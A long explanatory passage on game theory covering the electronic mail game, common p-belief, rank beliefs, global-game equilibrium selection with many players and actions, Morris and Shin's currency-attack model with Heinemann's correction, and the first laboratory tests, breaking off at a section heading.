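If θ is −0.4, player 1 stays out. If player 2 receives no message, either θ is −0.4, which had probability ½, or θ is 0.4 and the first message got lost, which had probability ¼. Player 2 therefore believes there is a ⅔ probability that θ is −0.4 and player 1 is staying out. Investing would yield at most −0.8 on average, so player 2 stays out as well.

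Next, suppose player 1 knows that θ is 0.4 but has received no answer. Either the message got lost, with probability ½, or it arrived and the answer got lost, with probability ¼. Given that no answer came, the probability is ⅔ that player 2 received nothing and stays out. Investing then yields at most 0.4 − ⅔ ≈ −0.27, so player 1 stays out despite knowing that θ is 0.4. The same calculation applies if player 2 has received one message but no answer to the reply. The reply got lost with probability ⅔, in which case player 1 has heard nothing back and stays out, so player 2 stays out too. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages, so neither player ever invests.

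More reliable computers do not help. If each message gets lost with probability λ (lambda), a player who is waiting for an answer gives their own last message a probability of

λ / (λ + (1 − λ)λ) = 1/(2 − λ)

of having been lost. This is always more than ½. With λ = 0.01, the computers send 100 messages on average when θ is 0.4, but each player is still 50.3 percent sure that the partner is one message behind. Investing at θ = 0.4 requires 60 percent confidence that the partner will invest, so nobody starts. Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues (2025), in *Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games*, found a similar result for a large population arranged in a circle, with a signal that travels round it until it dies out at a random time. Any player who might be the first to take the risk expects fewer than half of the others to join.

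The number of messages has the same role as the private signal in a global game. In both settings, a player on the point of switching actions thinks the partner is about equally likely to be on either side of that point. But only beliefs change along the chain of messages in the mail game, where θ is 0.4 whether one message has arrived or a hundred, while in the global game the payoffs gradually change too. The mail game also has only one dominance region, so elimination proceeds from one side. If θ were 0.6 in the better state and the messages were reliable, 40 percent confidence would be enough, the elimination would stop, and several equilibria would remain.

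Both games assume that players learn about each other only through their own information about the payoffs. *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game* (Grafenhofer and Kuhle, 2018) drops this assumption. In the military version of the story, two generals coordinate an attack by messenger, and one of them might see the messenger cross the first valley safely. The paper models this by also giving each player a private reading of the partner's message count, which is sometimes too high by one. If these errors are rare enough, many equilibria return. In some of them, one player relies mainly on their own count and the other relies mainly on the reading of the partner's count, which makes each easier for the other to predict. Whether more precise private information leads to a single outcome therefore depends on what the information is about.

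### Almost common knowledge

In 1989 Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a measure of how close players are to common knowledge, and Morris and Shin apply this measure to global games. Players p-believe an event if each gives it a probability of at least p. The event is common p-belief if they p-believe it, p-believe that they p-believe it, and so on without end. Common knowledge corresponds roughly to p = 1.

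Monderer and Samet also showed how to identify common p-belief without checking infinitely many levels of belief. An event is p-evident if all the players p-believe it whenever it happens. A claim is common p-belief exactly when a p-evident event has happened and all the players p-believe the claim whenever that event happens.

Suppose the computers in the mail game send only the first message, and it gets lost 1 percent of the time. When it arrives, player 2 knows that it has arrived and player 1 is 99 percent sure. The arrival is therefore 0.99-evident, and it makes θ = 0.4 common 0.99-belief. There is now an equilibrium in which player 1 invests if θ is 0.4 and player 2 invests if the message arrives. Player 1 expects to earn 0.4 − 0.01 = 0.39 by investing, and player 2 earns 0.4 after receiving the message. The players can coordinate without the automatic answers, even though those answers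 seemed to bring them closer to common knowledge. Grafenhofer and Kuhle note that Rubinstein had pointed out that several equilibria can return when the number of messages has an upper limit.

Any strict equilibrium can survive without common knowledge of the payoffs if they are common p-belief for a high enough p below 1. A player who deviates alone from a strict equilibrium does worse, so following it is still best if the others are likely enough to follow it. When the payoffs are common p-belief, each player can be confident enough that the others will follow the equilibrium and that they have the same confidence. Infinitely many levels of 99 percent belief can support coordination better than any finite number of levels of certainty.

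A global game provides many levels of near-certainty but not infinitely many. Morris and Shin return to normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ and ask when players p-believe that θ is at least k. For p above ½, the first n levels of p-belief hold only if both signals are at least

k + σΦ⁻¹(p) × (1 + (n − 1)√2).

Suppose σ = 0.006 and both players see 0.4. They have ten levels of 99 percent belief that θ is at least 0.2, but not an eleventh. If it were common knowledge that θ is above 0.2, both could reasonably invest, but in the global game they must stay out. A smaller σ adds levels, but the required signal still rises with each level, so no signal is high enough for all of them. For any p above ½ and any k, there is never common p-belief that θ is above k.

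The limit is ½ because a player whose signal is exactly k assigns probability ½ to the partner's signal being below k. The same even odds rule out every action except the risk-dominant one.

Whether the loss of common knowledge is small therefore depends on how one measures it. Measured level by level, the beliefs in a global game approach common knowledge as the noise shrinks. But Weinstein and Yildiz point out that they don't approach it if beliefs count as close only when they lead to similar behaviour. In *Essays on Information Economics*, Veiel (2025) reports work with Stephen Morris and Dirk Bergemann that uses a stricter measure of this kind. Two ways of informing players count as close if, with high probability, there is approximate common knowledge that the resulting beliefs are close.

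### Beliefs about rank

Some critics accept this mathematics but ask what the noisy signals correspond to in a real economy. Morris and Shin (2007) reply in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* that noise is just a convenient way to generate certain beliefs, and they try to identify those beliefs directly. They focus on rank beliefs. With two players, a rank belief is the probability a player assigns to having the higher estimate of θ.

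Morris and Shin illustrate the idea with a student who knows only their own exam score. A high score may mean that the student did better than the others, or that the exam was easy. If the student has no idea how hard the exam was, the score is little help in guessing their rank.

Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016), in *Common belief foundations of global games*, proved that players have a unique rationalizable action (one that survives iterated elimination) when there is approximate common certainty of rank beliefs. In the investment game, this condition holds if it is almost common knowledge that each player thinks their own estimate is about equally likely to be the higher or the lower of the two.

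The main step of the proof considers the player with the highest estimate, x, among those for whom staying out is still rationalizable. Staying out can be best for this player only if the partner stays out with probability at least x. But the partner can stay out only if the partner's estimate is no higher than x, and the player thinks this is about 50 percent likely. So x can't be much above ½, and anyone with a clearly higher estimate must invest. The same argument in reverse shows that anyone with an estimate clearly below ½ must stay out.

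Balbus and colleagues extend the theorem to a continuum of players and calculate the margin of error. Rank here means the share of players who are less optimistic. Suppose every rank belief is within 0.05 of ½, and this is common 0.95-belief. Players must then invest if their estimate is above 0.6 and stay out if it is below 0.4. These thresholds are each 0.1 away from ½. Half of that distance allows for rank beliefs that are not exactly ½, and the other half for other players who may have quite different beliefs.

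The theorem applies however the players formed their beliefs. It also shows that vague uncertainty is not enough to produce a unique outcome. The players must lack common knowledge of θ but have something close to common knowledge about their ranks. If θ is common knowledge, their estimates are identical, so neither can be higher and the condition fails.

The outcome can be unique even when rank beliefs are not ½. Morris and Shin (2007) show that, in a similar investment game, the outcome is unique if rank beliefs stay constant or fall as the signal rises. For example, Yildiz's players who are always 90 percent sure that their partner's signal is higher meet this condition, because their rank belief is 0.1 at every signal.

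Several actions can be rationalizable when rank beliefs rise with the signal, as they do for a student who knows what scores are normal. *Crises* (Morris and Yildiz, 2016) uses this to explain why sudden shocks trigger crises. In its model, each investor's return has a shared part and a personal part, and the investor sees only the sum. After moderately bad news, an investor thinks that others have probably done better, and may keep investing because those others might also invest. Extreme shocks are assumed to be much more common in the shared part, so after a very large fall, an investor attributes it to the shared part and can't tell whether others have done better. Rank beliefs return to about ½, and the investor continues only if investing is risk-dominant. If investors depend strongly enough on each other, they can keep investing at a return of 0.45 when everyone expected it, but not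 when it follows a sudden collapse from a much higher level.

### Other small changes in beliefs

Global-game noise is only one way to relax common knowledge, and Weinstein and Yildiz show that others can have the opposite effect. They reverse the mail game by replacing the bad state of −0.4 with a very good state of 1.2, where investing is dominant. As before, the computers exchange messages only if θ is 0.4, and each message has a 50 percent chance of getting lost.

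If player 2 has received no message, they think θ is 1.2 with probability ⅔ and invest. If player 1 knows that θ is 0.4 but has received no answer, there is a ⅔ probability that player 1's message was lost and that player 2 therefore invests. Player 1 then expects at least 0.4 − ⅓ ≈ 0.07 from investing, so player 1 invests too. The same argument applies for every number of messages, so both players always invest.

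Two players, one in each mail game, have computers that have sent and received a hundred messages in total. Both players know that θ is 0.4, know that their partners know it, and so on for a hundred levels, yet one must stay out while the other must invest.

Weinstein and Yildiz generalise this to all games that have finitely many players and actions and in which each action is dominant in some state. If an action is rationalizable given a player's beliefs in a finite model, then for every number k there are other beliefs that almost match the original ones for the first k levels but make that action the only rationalizable one. The construction starts with imagined partners who are certain that one of their actions is dominant. The player's beliefs then mix these partners in proportions that make the desired action best. Repeating this step moves the difference from the original beliefs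 to higher levels, where an observer is less likely to detect it.

Another of their examples, based on work by Morris and Shin, stays closer to the original global game. The players share a normal prior with mean y, and its variance shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation of the noise. As both go to zero, the cutoff c approaches the solution of

c = Φ(√π × (c − y)).

The cutoff is about 0.955 if y is 0 and about 0.045 if y is 1. In both cases the noise vanishes, and beliefs at every fixed level approach what they would be under common knowledge of θ. Yet at almost any θ between 0 and 1, players stay out if y is 0 and invest if y is 1.

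A researcher who can measure only finitely many levels of belief, with some error, cannot tell which of these situations the players are in. Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that a prediction from a theory of equilibrium selection is robust only if it holds for every rationalizable strategy. No prediction about the investment game at θ = 0.3 meets this condition. Weinstein and Yildiz agree with van Damme and Carlsson that the existence of several possible outcomes is fragile, since a slight change in beliefs can leave just one, but they deny that this fragility favours the risk-dominant outcome.

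Some games are less sensitive. *Expectations, Networks, and Conventions* (2020) cites an argument by Weinstein and Yildiz that very high levels of belief matter little in a fixed game where each player's best action is a weighted average of an unknown quantity and the others' expected actions. If the others' actions have a weight of ½, each level of belief matters half as much as the one before, and the tenth has a weight of about 0.001. In the investment game, the choice is all or nothing, so a doubt at one level can change an action completely and affect the next level just as strongly.

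### Which changes count as small?

In 1997 Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris proposed a test of robustness that gives risk dominance a special status. As Morris and Shin explain it, an equilibrium is robust if every game whose payoffs are almost always the original ones has an equilibrium in which players almost always play the original one. "Almost always" refers to probability under the prior that the players share before they receive any information, and that information can be of any kind.

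In games with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is robust. Kajii and Morris proved that if the players' required probabilities add up to at most 1, then any event with a high enough prior probability is very likely to be common belief at those probabilities. At θ = 0.4, staying out is robust because each player needs to assign a probability of only 0.4 to the other staying out, for a total of 0.8. Investing requires 0.6 from each, for a total of 1.2, so the result does not apply to it.

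Suppose that in the mail game the bad state of −0.4 has a prior probability of only 0.1 percent, and that 0.1 percent of messages get lost. "Both invest" fails the test because the argument for staying out still works at every step, so the players never invest, even though θ is 0.4 in 99.9 percent of cases.

In the reversed game, by contrast, the argument forces investment at θ = 0.4 only if more than a third of the messages get lost and the very good state of 1.2 has a prior probability above one in seven. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that their reversed game, where θ is 1.2 half the time, is far from the original game by Kajii and Morris's standard.

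They reply that in many real situations there was no earlier stage at which the players shared a prior. People have beliefs, and economists add the prior to describe them, so it makes little sense to call a change in beliefs large because it comes from a model with a very different prior. The test also depends heavily on the prior being common to all players. Without that requirement, Weinstein and Yildiz note, a robust equilibrium can exist only if all players but one have a dominant strategy, so the investment game has no robust equilibrium at any θ between 0 and 1.

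Rank beliefs offer a more direct defence of the global-game prediction. In a new situation, people may have no reason to think they are more optimistic than others, and they may expect others to think the same way. Whether this holds is easier to judge than the size of an imaginary measurement error. But the theorem requires near-agreement about rank at every level of belief, which a researcher can't observe any more than they can observe common knowledge of θ. People who have a firm idea of what is normal will also have different rank beliefs after good news than after bad news.

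Weinstein and Yildiz accept that a researcher who knows something about the prior can predict more than their theorem suggests. Suppose common knowledge, the original mail game and the reversed one are all possible. If the researcher finds that the players have many levels of knowledge that θ is 0.4, common knowledge is by far the most likely explanation, because long exchanges of messages are rare. This is a reason to use some criterion for selecting an equilibrium, but it doesn't particularly support the risk-dominant one, because when payoffs are common knowledge there is no noise to lead players to it.

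The objection is weakest when a known process produces the signals. In a laboratory, an experimenter can draw the state, add the errors and explain both steps to everyone, so the players have good reason to share a prior. In a currency crisis, nobody announces how traders got their information. An economist who predicts the risk-dominant outcome therefore has to argue that traders see themselves as typical and expect other traders to see themselves that way too.

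## What is selected with more than two players or two actions?

Van Damme and Carlsson's theorem covers two players with two actions each, but a currency crisis may involve thousands of traders, and a bank can often choose between several kinds of loan. Under fairly general conditions, noisy signals still leave a single outcome in these larger games. That outcome is harder to predict, because the two-player test of risk dominance no longer determines it and it sometimes depends on how the errors in the signals are distributed.

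### A crowd of investors

Morris and Shin extend the investment game to a continuum of players, where no single player affects the total. A player who invests gets θ − 1 + l, where l is the share of the others who invest, and a player who stays out gets 0. The prior and the signals are as before.

If everyone else uses the cutoff k, the expected share of them who invest equals the probability that any given one does. A player's expected payoff is therefore the same as against a single partner, and iterated elimination again leads to the cutoff ½.

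A player at the cutoff thus expects half of the others to invest on average. To find out how likely the other shares are, suppose a player sees x and everyone else invests when their signal is above x. In state θ, the share who invest is

l = 1 − Φ((x − θ)/σ).

This share is at most z if θ is at most x − σΦ⁻¹(1 − z). The player thinks θ is normally distributed around x with standard deviation σ, so the probability of this is

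Φ(−Φ⁻¹(1 − z)) = 1 − (1 − z) = z.

Every share is equally likely, so the share is below 10 percent with probability 0.1 and below 60 percent with probability 0.6. Morris and Shin call such beliefs Laplacian, after Pierre-Simon Laplace, who proposed giving unknown events equal probabilities. As with two players, the result does not depend on σ or on the normal distribution, because the player is as likely to rank near the top of the crowd as near the bottom.

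At the cutoff, investing yields x − 1 + ½ on average, which is 0 at x = ½. Only the average share of players who invest matters in this game, but in others the whole distribution of that share matters. Let π(l, θ) be the gain from the risky action in state θ when a share l of the other players choose it. If this gain rises with l and θ, and each action is dominant in some states, then with small noise there is a single threshold θ*, at which the average of π(l, θ*) over all shares l from 0 to 1 is zero.

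The shortcut from the two-player game also applies here. A player can estimate θ, suppose that every share is equally likely, and choose the best reply. This works even away from the cutoff, where the supposition is false.

### The currency attack

In Morris and Shin's 1998 model of currency attacks, each of a continuum of speculators either sells one unit of the currency short or does nothing. The outcome depends on three quantities:

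- The hurdle a(θ) is the share of speculators who must sell to bring down the peg. It rises with θ, because a stronger economy makes the peg cheaper to defend.
- The reward R(θ) is the fall in the exchange rate if the peg goes. It is smaller in a stronger economy.
- The cost t is what a speculator pays to sell.

A seller gains R(θ) − t if the attack succeeds and loses t if it fails. Each speculator sees a signal that is equally likely to be anywhere within ε of θ. Morris and Shin proved that speculators then sell if their signal is below a unique cutoff x*, and the peg falls if θ is below a unique threshold θ*.

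A speculator whose signal is x* thinks θ is equally likely to be anywhere from x* − ε to x* + ε. Across that range, the share of speculators with signals below x* falls evenly from 1 to 0. The speculator therefore has Laplacian beliefs about the size of the attack, and gives it a probability of 1 − a of clearing the hurdle. As the noise vanishes, x* and θ* come together, and indifference requires

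(1 − a(θ*)) × R(θ*) = t.

Morris and Shin (1998) gave a different condition, R(θ*)/2 = t, because they reasoned that a speculator at the threshold considers the peg equally likely to fall or hold. Heinemann (2000) showed in a comment that this is right only if an attack needs exactly half of the speculators to succeed. A speculator at the threshold thinks any other speculator is equally likely to sell or not, but an attack that needs 80 percent of speculators has only a 20 percent chance of success. Heinemann traced the mistake to a step in the proof that held x* and θ* fixed while the noise shrank. Morris and Shin accepted the correction.

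Suppose, for example, that the hurdle is θ when θ is positive and 0 otherwise, and that the reward is 1 − θ. With common knowledge, the currency is ripe for attack when θ is between 0 and 1 − t. With small noise, the condition becomes (1 − θ*)² = t, so θ* = 1 − √t.

| Cost of attacking, t | States ripe for attack under common knowledge | Peg falls below (corrected condition) | Peg falls below (1998 condition) |
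|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 to 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 0.09 | 0 to 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 0.16 | 0 to 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Raising the cost of attacking from 0.04 to 0.16 moves the edge of the ripe range by 0.12 and the threshold by 0.20. At θ = 0.7 and the higher cost, an attack would still be profitable if everyone joined, but nobody with a precise signal attacks.

The correction also reverses one of the paper's policy conclusions. The 1998 condition does not contain the hurdle, so Morris and Shin concluded that when speculators are well informed, neither their total wealth nor capital controls matter much. But if speculators become twice as rich, half as many of them can bring down the peg, and at a cost of 0.04 the corrected threshold rises from 0.80 to about 0.93. Capital controls raise the hurdle and so lower the threshold, and Heinemann stresses that this effect remains as information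 becomes precise.

Morris and Shin apply the same reasoning to debt. Each creditor can leave now with collateral worth κ, or wait for a project that pays them 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. In one version, the project succeeds if the share of creditors who leave is below θ/10. A creditor with Laplacian beliefs assigns success a probability of θ/10, and so waits only if θ is above 10κ. If θ has a standard normal prior, then before θ is known, debt without collateral is worth 0.50 and debt with collateral of 0.1 is worth 0.24. Collateral reduces the loss from failure but also makes creditors more willing to leave, and the second effect is larger in this case.

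### Any number of players and actions

In these examples everyone has the same payoffs and two actions. Van Damme and Carlsson had already extended their result to such games with any number of players, as Fukao (1994) notes in *Coordination Failures under Incomplete Information and Global Games*. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003) removed both restrictions in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*. Each player has a finite list of actions, ordered from lowest to highest, and the theorem makes four main assumptions about the payoffs:

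- A player gains more from moving to a higher action when others choose higher actions. This is what "strategic complementarities" means.
- The lowest action is dominant for everyone in low enough states, and the highest action in high enough states.
- A higher state makes higher actions strictly more attractive.
- The payoffs change continuously with the state.

The players see θ with small, bounded errors that do not depend on θ. As the errors shrink, only one strategy profile (one strategy for each player) survives iterated elimination. In that profile, each player's action rises with their signal, and at all but finitely many values of θ the players choose a Nash equilibrium of the game at that θ.

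Oyama's slides reproduce the main step of the proof. Suppose that the prior is flat and that two equilibrium profiles survive, with players moving up to higher actions at lower signals in the first than in the second. The first profile can be shifted to the right by a distance δ so that it touches the second but is nowhere above it. Where they touch, some player moves up at a signal c in the original first profile and at c + δ in the second. Under a flat prior, a player's beliefs about how far the others' signals are from their own are the same at every signal. The player therefore expects the others to act at least as high at c + δ in the second profile as at c in the first, and the state is also better by δ. Since the player is indifferent at c in the first profile, they would strictly prefer the higher action at c + δ in the second if δ were positive. But they are indifferent there too,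 so δ must be 0 and the two profiles are the same.

Complementarities can fail in applications. In Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner's model of bank runs, which Morris and Shin describe, early withdrawers share the bank's cash once there isn't enough to pay them all in full, so each further withdrawal makes running less attractive. Goldstein and Pauzner still proved that the equilibrium is unique, but they had to assume uniformly distributed errors.

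The theorem also relies on a single number that moves everyone's incentives in the same direction. Veiel studies two-player games in which the players instead see the whole payoff table with noise, and finds that with more than two actions, several equilibria can survive even as the noise vanishes. *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* (2026) describes the obstacle to a unique equilibrium as a cycle of better responses, which elimination can follow without settling on one outcome.

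### A game in which the noise matters

Frankel and colleagues' theorem guarantees one surviving profile for each distribution of errors, but that profile can differ between distributions. Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann (2013), in *Characterising Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, proved that once the payoffs at a given state are fixed, the selection there depends only on the error distribution. The players' prior, the way payoffs change in other states, and the state's distance from a dominance region make no difference. The selection at a given set of payoffs is therefore the same whether θ stands for the reward from an attack or for the hurdle.

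A three-player game in *Global Game Selections in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2023) shows how the errors can matter. Three people sit in a circle, and each decides whether to join a project at cost c. Joining is worth 5 if both neighbours join, 4 if only the right-hand neighbour does, 1 if only the left-hand neighbour does, and 0 if neither does. These numbers are one case of the paper's general formula. For costs between 1 and 5, the pure equilibria are everyone joining and nobody joining.

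Suppose all three use the same cutoff. A player whose signal is at the cutoff is equally likely to have the highest, middle or lowest of the three signals. With the highest, neither neighbour joins, and with the lowest, both do. With the middle signal, exactly one neighbour joins, and the value of joining depends on which one:

- If the errors are independent and have the same distribution, it is equally likely to be either neighbour. Joining is worth (0 + 2.5 + 5)/3 = 2.5 on average.
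- If the errors are correlated so that the middle signal always belongs to the person on the left of the highest, the neighbour who joins is on the middle player's right. Joining is worth (0 + 4 + 5)/3 = 3.
- If the middle signal always belongs to the person on the right of the highest, joining is worth (0 + 1 + 5)/3 = 2.

At a cost of 2.7, everyone joins under the second kind of error and nobody joins under the other two, however small the errors are. With any kind of error, everyone joins if the cost is below 2 and nobody joins if it is above 3.

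The selection can depend on the noise in players' signals even when their errors are not correlated. Morris and Shin report a model of currency attacks with one large speculator and many small ones, in which the selection depends on how precise the large speculator's signal is compared with the others'. This is a serious limitation in practice because an outside observer rarely knows how well informed a large fund is.

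### When the noise does not matter

In the circle game, players care which of the others join. If players have the same payoffs and care only how many join, the shape of the noise does not affect which equilibrium is selected. In every ranking of three players' signals, one is highest, one is in the middle and one is lowest. Averaged over the players, the chances that none, one or both of the others join are therefore one third each, even if no single player assigns those chances.

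Morris and Shin give an example with three investors, two of whom have far more precise signals than the third. Investing pays θ if both others invest, θ − 0.8 if one does and θ − 1 if neither does. (The 0.8 is one value of a number they leave open.) At their cutoffs, the players hold these beliefs:

| | Both others invest | One invests | Neither invests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each well-informed player | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
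| The third player | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average of the three players | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |

All three are indifferent at θ = 0.6, which is also the threshold for a player with Laplacian beliefs.

A potential function gives a more general test. It assigns a number to each outcome, such that whenever one player switches actions, the number changes by exactly that player's gain or loss. Let g(j) be the gain from investing when j others invest, in a game where all n players have the same payoffs. The potential of an outcome with k investors is then

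V(k) = g(0) + g(1) + … + g(k − 1).

"All invest" has a higher potential than "nobody invests" if the n gains add up to more than zero. That sum divided by n is the average gain under Laplacian beliefs, so in these games the action played in the highest-potential outcome is also the best reply to Laplacian beliefs. The potential depends only on the payoffs, not on the noise.

Many games have no exact potential, but a weaker version often exists. "All invest" is a strict monotone potential maximiser if some function of the set of investors meets two conditions. The function must be highest when everyone invests, and whenever a player joins a set of investors, that player's gain, multiplied by a fixed positive weight for the player, must be at least as large as the rise in the function. The condition for "nobody invests" is the mirror image. Morris and colleagues proved that in two-action games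 with complementarities, an outcome is selected under every noise distribution if and only if it is a maximiser of this kind.

With three actions, such a maximiser is sufficient but not necessary for the selected equilibrium to be independent of the noise distribution. Basteck and Daniëls, in *Every symmetric 3 x 3 global game of strategic complementarities is noise independent*, proved that this independence holds in all symmetric two-player, three-action games with strategic complementarities, including those without a maximiser. Oyama and Takahashi found that some of these games have no equilibrium that passes Kajii and Morris's robustness test. An equilibrium can therefore be selected under every noise distribution in a global game but not be robust to other kinds of small uncertainty about payoffs.

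Basteck and colleagues list the cases in which counting players and actions is enough. All of them assume complementarities.

| Players | Actions | Same payoffs for all? | Can the noise distribution matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 each | Not required | Never |
| 2 | 2 for one, any number for the other | Not required | Never |
| Any number | 2 each | Yes | Never |
| 2 | 3 each | Yes | Never |
| 2 | 4 each | Yes | In some games |
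| 3 | 3 each | Yes | In some games |
| 2 | 3 each | No | In some games |
| 3 | 2 each | No | In some games |

One proposed approach to larger games is to order the actions and treat each neighbouring pair as a smaller game. The full game selects an action if every smaller game below it selects the higher of its two actions and every smaller game above it selects the lower. If the noise doesn't affect the selection in any of the smaller games, it doesn't affect the selection in the full game either.

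One example is a firm that needs loans from three lenders. A lender who doesn't lend keeps 1. An unsecured loan returns 0 if neither of the others lends, ⅔ if one does and 2 if both do. A lender with Laplacian beliefs considers these three cases equally likely, so the expected return on the loan is (0 + ⅔ + 2)/3 ≈ 0.89. This is less than 1, so nobody lends.

Now the firm also offers loans backed by collateral. Such a loan returns ⅔ if neither of the others lends, and 4/3 if the project is only partly financed. The firm counts as fully financed if both others lend and at least one of their loans is unsecured, and then the secured loan returns 3/2. In the small game between no loan and a secured loan, the secured loan is worth (⅔ + 4/3 + 4/3)/3 ≈ 1.11, compared with 1 for not lending. In the small game between the two kinds of loan, the others might make two secured loans, one of each, or two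 unsecured loans. The secured loan is then worth (4/3 + 3/2 + 3/2)/3 ≈ 1.44 and the unsecured one (⅔ + 2 + 2)/3 ≈ 1.56. Since a secured loan beats no loan and an unsecured loan beats a secured one, everyone makes an unsecured loan. The firm is financed only because it offers collateral, even though no lender takes it.

The method also applies to the effort game of Van Huyck and colleagues, in which raising one's effort by a step was worthwhile only for a subject at least 50 percent sure that nobody else would stay lower. Basteck and colleagues show that the higher effort is selected if these required probabilities add up to less than 1 across the group, and the lower effort if they add up to more. As before, this follows from the ranking. Only the player who is lowest relative to their own cutoff finds all the others above theirs, so the probabilities that players can hold at their cutoffs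 add up to 1. In groups of 14 to 16, the required probabilities add up to between 7 and 8, which selects the lowest effort. Most subjects ended up choosing it, although they had no noisy signals. When effort was free, the sum was 0, which selects the highest effort.

### Three rules that come apart

In symmetric games with two players and two actions, the global-game selection, the best reply to Laplacian beliefs, and Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance all give the same equilibrium. In larger games they can differ, because each rests on a different assumption about how the other players' choices are related.

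In a stag hunt with n hunters, the stag is worth 1 to each hunter if all take part and nothing otherwise, while a hare is worth x. A hunter with Laplacian beliefs assigns probability 1/n to all the others taking part. The global game therefore selects the stag if x is below 1/n.

Risk dominance, Harsanyi and Selten's rule, starts from a different belief when there are many players. Each hunter first supposes that the others act as a block, all hunting the stag with some probability z, and so hunts the stag if z is above x. Every z is assumed to be equally likely, so each hunter appears to hunt the stag with probability 1 − x. The rule then assumes that the hunters choose independently and selects the best reply, which is the stag if (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹ is above x. In general a further stage adjusts these expectations, but it changes nothing here. With two hunters, both risk dominance and the global-game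 selection switch at x = ½. With three, the global-game selection switches at 0.33 and risk dominance at 0.38, and with ten they switch at 0.10 and about 0.18. When x is between the two switching points, risk dominance selects the stag and the global game selects the hare.

In a global game the other players' choices are correlated because all the signals contain the same θ, so even a hunter who knows how the game works can't treat those choices as independent.

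When players have different payoffs, the global-game selection can also differ from the best reply to Laplacian beliefs. Suppose three producers in an effort game need to be at least 10, 20 and 60 percent sure, respectively, that both others will make the higher effort. These probabilities add up to 0.9, which is less than 1, so the higher effort is selected whatever the noise. With Laplacian beliefs, each producer would think there was only a one-third chance that both others would make the higher effort, so the producer who needs 60 percent would refuse. In the global game, this producer has a slightly higher cutoff than the others and is therefore more confident at that cutoff that both will make the effort. The difference between the cutoffs shrinks with the noise, but stays large enough relative to the noise for the producer to remain confident.

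A third action can separate the rules even with two identical players. Morris and Shin give this example, in which the table shows the payoff to the player who chooses the row:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 0 | −6 |
| Middle | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| High | −3 | 0 | 2 |

The global game selects Low, even though Middle is the best response to a partner who is equally likely to choose any of the three actions, and High risk-dominates each of the other two when the actions are compared in pairs.

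To see why, suppose higher actions earn a small bonus that depends on the signal, and the players' signals have independent errors from the same distribution. Players then choose Low at low signals, High at high signals and Middle in a narrow band between. Let q be the probability, for a player at either edge of the band, that the partner's signal falls inside it. At the lower edge, the partner chooses Low with probability ½, Middle with probability q and High with probability ½ − q. Moving up from Low to Middle gains 1 − 5q before the bonus. At the upper edge, the probabilities of Low and High swap, and moving up from Middle to High gains 2q − ½.

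High can spread only if both gains are positive, which is impossible because q would have to be both below 0.2 and above 0.25. Low can spread only if both are negative, which is true for any q between 0.2 and 0.25. High would beat Low if they were the only two actions, but here players who move up from Low have to pass through Middle.

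## What did the first laboratory tests find?

In two early experiments, researchers drew the state at random, gave subjects noisy private signals of it, and compared their choices with the theory's prediction. The economist Rosemarie Nagel worked on both. One used groups of 15 and a state that could take any value in a range, while the other used pairs and only five possible states.

### A currency attack for fifteen students

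Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, turned Morris and Shin's model of currency attacks into a game for 15 students. Each student chose between a safe action, A, and a risky action, B. A always paid a fixed amount T, which was 20 in one half of the session and 50 in the other. B paid the state, Y, if at least

15(80 − Y)/Z

of the 15 students chose it, and nothing otherwise. Z was 60 in most sessions and 100 in a few. Choosing B corresponds to selling the currency, and T to the cost that a speculator saves by not selling. The instructions mentioned neither currencies nor attacks.

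A high Y represents a weak economy, so the scale runs in the opposite direction to θ in the original model. As Y rises, B pays more and also needs fewer people:

| State Y | People needed, Z = 60 | People needed, Z = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 9 |
| 32 | 12 | 8 |
| 44 | 9 | 6 |
| 56 | 6 | 4 |
| 68 | 3 | 2 |
| 76 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose T is 20, Z is 60 and everyone knows Y. If Y is below 20, A is dominant because B pays less than 20 even if it succeeds. If Y is 76 or more, B is dominant because it succeeds even if only one person chooses it. Between these values, everyone choosing A and everyone choosing B are both equilibria.

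The computer drew Y from the range 10 to 90, with every value equally likely. In some sessions it announced Y to all 15 students. In the others, each student saw only a private signal, which was equally likely to be anywhere within 10 of Y. A round had ten separate situations, each with its own Y. The experimenters left the ten numbers unsorted to avoid suggesting a cutoff. After each round, the students learned every Y, how many people had chosen B, and what they had earned. They played eight rounds with one value of T and then eight with the other.

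According to Heinemann's lecture slides, *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games*, the published study had 29 sessions in Frankfurt and Barcelona. Information about Y was public in 14 sessions and private in 15. Six of the 29 were control sessions with experienced subjects, more rounds or higher stakes.

### The predicted cutoff

When the noise is small, the selected action is the best reply to Laplacian beliefs. A player with these beliefs thinks that the number of other people choosing B is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 14, which gives 15 possibilities. At Y = 44, with Z = 60, B needs nine people, so the player needs eight of the others. Seven of the 15 possibilities, from 8 to 14, are enough. B therefore yields on average

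44 × 7/15 = 20.5,

just above the safe payoff of 20. Slightly below Y = 44, B needs ten people and only six possibilities are enough, so it yields 17.6. The predicted cutoff is therefore 44. The same calculation for T = 50 gives 64.

These predictions are for very precise signals, but the signals in the experiment could be wrong by as much as 10. That much noise lowers the equilibrium cutoff for T = 20 to 41.8. A player whose signal is 41.8 thinks Y is equally likely to be anywhere from 31.8 to 51.8. If Y is near the top of that range, almost everyone else has a signal above the cutoff, and eight people are enough for B to succeed. If Y is near the bottom, hardly anyone else has a signal above the cutoff, and B needs at least twelve people. Averaged over the range, B yields exactly 20. For T = 50, the noise raises the cutoff from 64 to 66.0.

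In the sessions where Y was announced, theory alone allows any cutoff from 20 to 76 when T is 20. The predicted cutoff of 44 applies to these sessions only if people treat the announced Y as if it were slightly noisy.

### How researchers infer a threshold from choices

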